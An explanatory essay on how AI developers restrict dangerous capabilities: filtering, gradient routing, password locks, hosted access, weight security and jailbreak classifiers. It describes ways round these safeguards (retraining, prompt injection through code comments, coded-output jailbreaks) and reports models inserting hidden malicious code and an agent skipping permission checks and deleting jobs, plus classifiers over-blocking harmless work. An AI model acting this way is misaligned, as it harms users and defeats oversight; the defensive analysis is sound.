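2. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, the training program blocks the gradients of all other weights, so only the reserved part learns from it.
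3. When the model reads certain articles labelled as something else, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest learns to work without it.
4. The remaining text, whose labels may be unreliable, trains the whole model in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Restoring the model's biology knowledge to its normal level took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 50 steps after RMU. The method required about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

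The procedure still works when some text is mislabelled. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a bilingual model of 64 million weights, deliberately leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and then removed its Spanish. Afterwards, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This is because once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish mostly changed them too.

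Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted topic to every layer of the model. A layer's output is

*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ *m<sub>i</sub>* *E<sub>i</sub>*(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

where *h*<sub>in</sub> is the layer's input, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the shared core and every other *E<sub>i</sub>* is the module for one topic. Each *m<sub>i</sub>* is either 1 or 0, and the core's is always 1. Of all these methods, GRAM comes closest to putting a feature flag inside a model, because the operator can turn off a topic by setting one number to zero.

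Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Virology papers always updated the virology module, but they updated the shared weights in only about half of the batches. With a module turned off, the model did about as badly on that topic as a model with the topic filtered out of its training data. It also resisted a short retraining about as well as the filtered model, whereas the same retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt. The four modules could be turned on or off in any combination, giving 16 possible versions of one model. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

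However, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary program code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted other papers of the same kind, but did not test whether it could find a flaw in a program. A model could plausibly do that with the module switched off if its core had learned enough from code. The researchers acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible where a restricted skill overlaps with a wanted one, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

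### Skills that need a password

A developer can also leave the skill in the model and train it to use that skill only when given a credential. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied hidden capabilities using a capable model trained to answer normally when the prompt contained a secret password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. *Locket* (2025) describes a commercial use, comparing the idea to software that ships with its premium features locked until the customer pays.

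This looks like the check in the reporting tool but is much less secure. The password is just text in the prompt that the model has learned to associate with good answers. According to *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), anyone who can retrain the model can teach it to behave as if the password were there, without knowing the password, and a few examples were enough to recover the locked skills. The paper proposes moving the authorization out of the prompt and into the released model.

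On a developer's own server, a password lock would add protection beyond the usual login check only if it resisted clever prompting better than an ordinary refusal does.

### What else goes with the skill

Removing a hazardous capability can also remove legitimate knowledge. One reason is that classifiers flag harmless material as hazardous. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of only 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous biology, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Better classifiers could reduce that loss, but they would not help with dual-use knowledge.

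Barez and colleagues add that even after a particular attack technique has been successfully removed, a model may rebuild it from basic programming concepts that nobody would want to remove. They also expect side effects on safety, since a model that knows nothing about security flaws may write code that contains them or fail to recognise a dangerous request.

Rathi and Radford tested part of that last worry by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, apparently because it had learned to recognise unfamiliar material. It did not refuse noticeably more questions on other subjects. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them refuse one branch of medicine and discuss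 another.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a certain paper, but could hardly answer without it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstract, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

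A model that only repeats a dangerous passage the attacker has already found adds little, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, but a capable model can also explain the passage, adapt it to the attacker's equipment and find mistakes in an attempt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that even successful unlearning appears insufficient in models that are good at learning from their prompts, and models tend to get better at this as they become more capable.

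A developer that runs the model itself can use this weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model on filtered data and keeping the dual-use knowledge in a separate database, which the model may consult only when working for a trusted user. Conventional code can control access to a database exactly.

### The cost of separate weights

Removing a skill from a model removes it for every user of that copy, including defenders. A developer that relies on filtering has to train separate models to give biologists one set of abilities and security engineers another. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, training five versions took five times as much computing as training one. The developer must also keep every version running, even those with few users. Roland and colleagues consider this approach prohibitive for frontier models, where a single training run is extremely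 expensive.

GRAM would avoid most of that expense because one training run produces all the versions, which share most of their weights. Adopting it would still considerably change a complicated production process, and the authors expect some developers to prefer not to use it. A developer that relies on classifiers instead can revise them after the model is finished.

Filtering and routing also require the developer to name the topic before training begins. If a capability turns up only in tests of the finished model, as the viral-shell skill did at Anthropic, it is too late to filter the data or reserve weights for the topic. The developer can still try unlearning, but it has the worst record of these methods on relearning tests.

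### When the weights are public

Despite these limits, changing the weights is the only safeguard that could still work after the weights are released. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's logins, classifiers and monitoring. Refusals the model has learned remain in the weights, but retraining can remove them. The remaining obstacle is the difficulty of teaching the model something it does not know.

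That difficulty is a work factor of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, since an attacker with the equipment and expertise to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to get. The harmless stand-in material and questions they borrowed cost over $200,000 to produce, and producing dangerous material would require rarer expertise. We don't know how much of it an attacker would need. Filtering may therefore stop a person with a rented computer but fail against a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and documents.

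Developers have begun to use these methods in open-weight releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI used some of them in its gpt-oss models and reported from its own tests that versions it had retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors for which anyone had reported such tests before release. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the companies that claimed to filter their training data and found that none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

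## Hosted access and limits on the interface

A developer that cannot reliably remove a skill from the weights can still keep the weights to itself and let customers use the model only through its servers. Shevlane calls this structured access, a controlled interaction meant to stop people from using an AI system harmfully and from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding it. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

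Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop a user from changing the model or making a copy that lacks the use controls. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could leave medical text out of the training data or turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Both are use controls, and both can fail once customers have the weights, because customers can retrain the model on medical text or pass the weights to somebody the developer turned away.

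Most other safeguards, such as classifiers, identity checks and monitoring, depend on hosting. They run on the host's server, and customers cannot skip them because they can only reach the model through that server. Hosting also lets the developer cut off a customer, either by its own choice or on a government's order.

Some models have to run on the user's own hardware. A self-driving car, for example, cannot count on an internet connection. Shevlane considers such models hard to protect, but describes several methods that researchers have proposed. One, MimosaNet, discourages retraining by adding weights that don't affect the model's performance unless someone alters them, which ruins it. Others make the model work well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in trusted hardware.

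### What the host can withhold

A host can enforce several limits with conventional code because enforcing them does not require interpreting what a request means. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background information such as the training data. The host can grant or refuse each one separately.

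Withholding the weights prevents customers from inspecting or modifying the model, so they cannot disable the parts that produce refusals. It does not affect what the model will write in an answer. Withholding the weights also hinders safety research, much of which consists of inspecting and modifying models. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped some projects because they could not get enough access to suitable models. As one remedy, Shevlane recommends in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that researchers send their analysis code to the host, which runs it on the model and returns the results. He leaves open how much of a model's workings a host can expose this way before an attacker could steal the model.

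Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples. A host that disallows it prevents customers from training away the model's refusals. Shevlane suggests allowing fine-tuning but having the host vet each proposed change. Vetting may be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues undid one safeguard, circuit breaking, by retraining models on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a host that only searched the customer's examples for dangerous material could miss the harm. Even if the host disallows all fine-tuning, a user can give the model new facts by putting documents in the prompt.

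The host can also hide the token probabilities and return only the text. The probabilities would show in one response that "clear" has a 12% chance of following "The sky is", but a user who sees only the text has to send the prompt repeatedly and count how often "clear" appears. The typical error of this estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true probability and *n* the number of repetitions, so it takes about 1,000 repetitions to measure 12% to within one percentage point. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes each answer less useful for training an imitation of the model. It also removes one way for people who write jailbreaks to see whether a new wording has made a helpful answer more likely. It doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants the text, because the answer is unchanged.

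Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the host can withhold that too. Rivals want this text as training material, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes an attempt by the Chinese company Moonshot to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has returned summaries of the reasoning by default. In Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens many of the main model's remarks between tool uses. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the skill those models gained in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

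A host can also refuse to provide tools such as a web browser or a network connection. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, ten runs led to actions against real targets, mostly by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor and offered an open-source project a bug fix containing hidden malicious code. It could not have done this without a connection. But the host's limit covers only the tools on its own machines, and customers who use the API can supply their own. The model writes a command as text, and the customer's program carries it out and sends back the result.

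Limits on request volume make it harder to get an answer by asking repeatedly. With the model that refuses 99 times out of 100, a limit of five attempts instead of 100 cuts the user's chance of an answer from 63% to about 5%. A quota would also have hindered the search that found the OpenBSD flaw, because that search took about a thousand runs. Quotas are less suited to stopping people from copying a model by training on its answers. Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough to do this successfully, and a large company can easily send that many legitimate requests. Users can also get around a quota by spreading their requests over many accounts.

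Finally, the host can refuse requests from networks it has not approved. An address is either on the approved list or not, and honest users soon notice if they are wrongly blocked. Some customers of Claude Security, a product in which Anthropic's models scan code for vulnerabilities, use this kind of check on their accounts at the code-hosting site GitHub, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists the addresses they need to approve. But a network address identifies a machine, not the person using it, so an intruder who controls an approved machine can still get through.

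Someone who steals an API key can use a hosted model only until the provider cuts off access, because the key doesn't give them a copy of the weights. In spring 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, and that nobody took any weights.

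### Products with a fixed purpose

All of these limits leave customers free to type whatever they like. A developer can remove that freedom by selling a product that does one job. Shevlane's example is a Google service that recognises only the faces of a particular set of celebrities.

It is harder to make a general language model do only one job. Shevlane describes a chatbot meant to answer only mathematics questions. It added each user's question to the end of a fixed text, which contained two mathematics questions with answers and a question about an American election with the reply "Sorry, I only answer questions about mathematics." The designers could only hope that the model would generalise from these examples, because the user still wrote part of the prompt.

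Claude Security has no such question box for its scans. It has run them on Mythos 5 since 21 August 2026, and companies with Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without being approved to use Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it, and that the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch. The customer chooses which code to scan, and Mythos returns a list of findings, each with a category, a severity rating and a suggested fix. In outline, the server's code might look like this.

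```python
def scan_project(session, project):
    user = authenticate(session)
    if user is None or not can_scan(user, project):
        return "You cannot scan this project."
    findings = mythos(SCAN_INSTRUCTIONS, project.code, project.threat_model)
    return [{name: f[name] for name in ALLOWED_FIELDS} for f in findings]
```

The developer writes `SCAN_INSTRUCTIONS`, and the last line returns only the fields on an approved list. This restriction is closer to a feature flag than any other a developer can put around a model. Scanning has its own entry point, so the developer can turn it off without affecting anything else. A scan request is a function call, so the program can recognise it without interpreting any language. A tester can check who may start a scan and which fields come back. The contents of those fields are less certain, because Mythos writes them. The code can confirm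 that a finding includes text in the suggested fix field, but not that the text contains only a fix.

Anthropic also keeps Mythos out of the steps after the scan. A customer who clicks "Fix" goes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses the models that customer already has access to. A version of the scanner also runs inside Claude Code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, only the hosted product scans with Mythos. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

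A limited interface is much less useful to customers. The security company Tenable had direct access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. In one month, 11 of its experts used over 40 billion tokens, according to Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*. They analysed source code, wrote exploits (working attacks on a flaw), attacked running programs and worked out what compiled programs do without seeing their source. A Claude Security customer gets the source code analysis, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, or for help with a suspicious program whose source code is unavailable.

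### Misusing a scanner

Customers cannot chat with Mythos, but they supply much of its input. They choose the code, which can contain comments in plain English. They can also add documents about the system and edit the threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) reports that later scans use this material to decide which problems to flag. Customers can also have the threat model rewritten through each project's chat, which runs on a different model. An attacker could hide instructions in any of this text, for example by using a code comment to request a complete exploit in the description of the finding. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended scope, but does not describe them in the announcement.

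Even without hidden instructions, a customer could scan somebody else's code. Anthropic's terms of use require customers to scan only code that they or their company own. But to connect code from a site other than GitHub, a customer gives an address and an access token, which show that the customer can read the code but not that they own it. Anybody can also copy an open-source program into their own account. The scanner's exact checks therefore do not solve the earlier problem of distinguishing a program's maintainer from a thief.

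The findings would be useful to the thief because each one gives the file and lines of the flaw, explains how an attacker would reach and exploit it, and states what conditions the attack needs. Findings from Codex Security, a comparable scanner from OpenAI, also analyse the path of an attack. Even a patch with no explanation reveals a lot. A patch for the OpenBSD flaw would add a check on the start of a range, so a reader could see that the check had been missing.

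How much work remains to exploit a flaw depends on its type. Anthropic's help page illustrates SQL injection, a common type, with a few characters that an attacker could type into a form to change a database query. Somebody who knows which form is vulnerable needs little else. A memory flaw in a browser might still take an expert weeks to exploit, and a Claude Security customer would have to do that work without Mythos. The product therefore withholds more help from somebody attacking a hard target than an easy one.

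Anthropic itself treats detailed findings as sensitive. Its public dashboard of vulnerabilities uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a record of the finding that includes the steps to reproduce it, so that Anthropic can later prove what it had found without disclosing the details now. This caution is reasonable because repairs are slow. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, but maintainers had made only 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A customer who scanned a copy of one of these projects could well receive a finding that its maintainers had never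 seen.

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched with that announcement, handles ownership differently. The core maintainers of an open-source project apply for free scans, and Anthropic assesses each application individually. The reports explain how to reproduce each flaw, and Anthropic sends them without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, who values reports with a working exploit because an engineer can verify them immediately. An attacker would value them for the same reason, so OSS Scanner's safety depends on whom Anthropic sends them to. Claude Security accepts a much wider group of customers, and its safety depends more on limiting what they receive.

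### Keeping the weights

These limits hold only as long as nobody else has the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect them, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. It argued that weights deserve special protection because a thief gets the result of the training without paying for it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

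RAND's study identified 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated how feasible each was for different attackers. The attackers ranged from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of one of the study's co-authors. The study also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with measures for each.

The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. RAND estimated that frontier models already took up terabytes of storage, while a thousand-token answer takes up about four kilobytes. A two-terabyte model is therefore as large as 500 million such answers. If the host limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model to 10 megabits per second, copying the file over that connection takes more than 18 days, and somebody may notice in that time. The limit does not stop an attacker who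 removes a disk or finds another connection.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten protections for its weights, including a limit of this kind. Two people must approve access to the weights, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic intends these protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to ai.rud.is, the company explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several previously unknown flaws, and it says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. The public version of the report omits caveats about six of the ten protections, so outsiders cannot tell how well those six work.

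Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than this. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, notes that they name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. That is a guess about good practice, and it is little evidence that developers could withstand a determined state.

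Copies held by cloud providers increase the risk of theft. A developer that needs more computing power may have to run its model in data centres belonging to several companies, and Anthropic's risk report warns that their security is uneven. A thief needs to breach only one of them. If each of five hosts had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real risk.

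The report also points out that an attacker who wants an unrestricted model has more reason to steal the weights when a developer verifies customers more strictly and makes its models harder to copy through their answers. Developers that tighten these restrictions therefore also need to protect the weights better.

After a model's weights are stolen, the host can still close accounts and change its classifiers, but these measures affect only people who use its servers, and the thief can run the model without them. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic lists the unauthorised removal of a model's weights first in its definition of a critical safety incident.

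### The developer's own staff

Restrictions on customers also don't apply to the people who run the servers. A developer's researchers need to train a model, test it without safeguards and study its internals, often before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic internally trains and tests exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Limits on the customer interface don't restrict access to such models.

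The developer can impose separate rules on its staff, and preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" is one of the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The August risk report describes a gap in these rules. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources to an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping those checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

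## Refusal training and classifiers

A host that lets customers enter any prompt can train its model to refuse some requests, use a separate classifier to block them, or do both. Anthropic does both with Fable 5.

In refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to refuse such requests. The model generates refusals the same way it generates any other text, and it keeps the knowledge it would need to answer. If refusal training is the only safeguard, an attacker only has to find a wording that makes a refusal unlikely.

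A classifier has its own weights and returns a score instead of a reply. It reads the request, the answer or both, and ordinary code on the server blocks the exchange if the score is too high. An attacker then needs text that gets the model to help and also gets a low score from the classifier.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how much each safeguard reduces harmful answers. They took a random tenth of the prompts that outside testers had written to attack a guarded Claude model and replayed them against versions with different safeguards. About 16% of the prompts drew harmful detail from a version with no refusal training. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding another on answers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many testers had changed the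 meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

Refusal training works better against people who ask plainly. Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos 5, without classifiers, 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and the model refused about 90% of the time. It also helped 99.6% of the time on 61 legitimate security requests. Opus 4.8 refused 95% of the malicious requests but helped with only 95% of the legitimate ones. A later model, Sonnet 5, refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it also refuses more harmless ones. Developers have to retrain a model to change this balance, whereas they can adjust a classifier by changing one number.

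### Thresholds and base rates

That number is the threshold, the score above which the server blocks an exchange. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

Because most requests are harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags even a small percentage of them will block many harmless requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

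In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), *t* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. If 1 request in 100 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, the same classifier would be right in about two blocks out of three. At the original base rate, cutting *f* to 0.05% would reduce the wrong blocks to about 500, but they would still outnumber the correct ones by five to one. A single block is therefore weak evidence against the customer who triggered it.

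If the developer lowered the threshold until the classifier caught 99.9% of harmful requests, and this raised *f* to 5%, the service would block 45,000 more harmless requests to catch, on average, less than one additional harmful request. That could be worthwhile if the harmful request might help somebody start an epidemic, but it would hardly be worthwhile if the request might help somebody deface a website.

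Sharma and colleagues searched for the combination of classifier thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits on false positives. One limit allowed the classifiers to wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The version for chemical weapons lets a model explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category of allowed and blocked content. The developer then translates and paraphrases these examples, wraps them in known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new subject, the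 developer edits the rules and generates new examples.

One classifier reads the request. Another reads the answer as the model produces it and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the server can stop an answer partway through.

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws). They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that 183 people took an active part and spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. The most successful participant got six answers in full detail across all their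 reports combined.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a mistake in the conventional code around the classifier. After the classifier flagged an answer, the code still sent participants up to 128 more tokens. Even when a classifier judges an answer correctly, it can't stop that answer from reaching the user unless the surrounding code acts on the judgement.

The classifiers in this test were too strict for a real product, since they refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons with smaller classifiers, more rules about harmless content and new thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It increased the computation needed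 to run the model by 23.7%. With these classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. But the human testers, who found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, had attacked only the strict prototype and not this later version.

In a later test, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used the same two-classifier design with a threshold that kept false positives low enough for everyday use. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. Four of these, which took an average of 27 hours' work, got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

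Some of the successful attacks scattered a request through harmless material so that the classifier on requests did not detect it. Others got the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless on its own, and the classifier on answers was not given the request. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious jailbreaks about half as often, but this classifier cost 50% more to run.

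### A cheaper first check

To cut the cost, the researchers put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. The cheap check can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anything itself and only decides which exchanges need a closer look. In the final system, it is a linear probe, a small formula that reads the values computed inside the main model:

*p* = *σ*(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

*ψ* is the list of internal values for the current token, *W* is a list of numbers learned in training, one for each value, and *b* is another learned number. The dot means the probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50% and 4 becomes 98%. The system averages the totals over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.

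The main model has already computed *ψ* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Like the classifier that Armstrong and colleagues used to identify a question's subject, the probe reads a pattern spread over many neurons. Because skills overlap, a developer can't remove just one, but a probe only has to detect that the model is using it.

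When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests.

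The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets answers to at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
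| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the single classifier and less than one-twenty-fifth as much as the original pair. False positives fell by less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. That comparison is between the new system's 0.05% and the 0.38% from 2025, but the researchers' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%.

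The gain in security is also less certain. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions, though one method worked on at least six. The bounty on the third system also produced no method that worked on all eight, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

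### What Fable 5's classifiers cover

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a year before Fable 5, it added safeguards against universal jailbreaks because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that these safeguards met the company's own standard, though the public version leaves out sensitive details.

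Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that would speed up the development of advanced AI. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the server tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a process called fallback. By default, the API blocks the request and gives the reason, but developers can turn on fallback.

Anthropic first planned a different safeguard for AI development. The original system card, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said that users would not see this safeguard at work. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, it changed the safeguard to a visible fallback. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn which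 wordings trigger it, but honest users who don't notice it can't complain when it affects them.

At launch, Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions in its early data. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because a session can contain many requests. For example, if every session had 20 requests, and each had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would include a fallback.

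### Tests of the cybersecurity safeguards

Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with the server set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and reports that the model made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. An unnamed outside partner sent single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

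Anthropic also ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Other outside testers had not found one for long hacking tasks either, but AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. Anthropic concludes in the system card that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic itself published all of these results. The AISI result deserves particular weight because a company has little reason to exaggerate a tester's success against its own product, and because AISI had so little time.

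### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it believed were harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. If cybersecurity requests are ranked from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, the company starts blocking well within the harmless range, so that an attacker who gets slightly past that boundary still gets nothing dangerous. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

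In a later post, Anthropic listed four categories of request and what the classifiers should do with each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large share as a margin |
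| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

The line between flaws that other models can find and flaws they miss is hard to enforce, because a request to check a program reads the same whether the program contains a simple mistake or one like the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Nobody knows which kind it contains until the model has checked.

### The classifier retrained in June

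Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards soon after the launch. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led to the government order under which Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June.

Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed nothing dangerous. In its own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The Amazon researchers had bypassed only what the company calls the safety margin, and had not gotten the model to answer the harmful requests that the margin guards against, according to Anthropic.

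Anthropic nonetheless worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because the classifier was trained to catch that technique, the 99% figure is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

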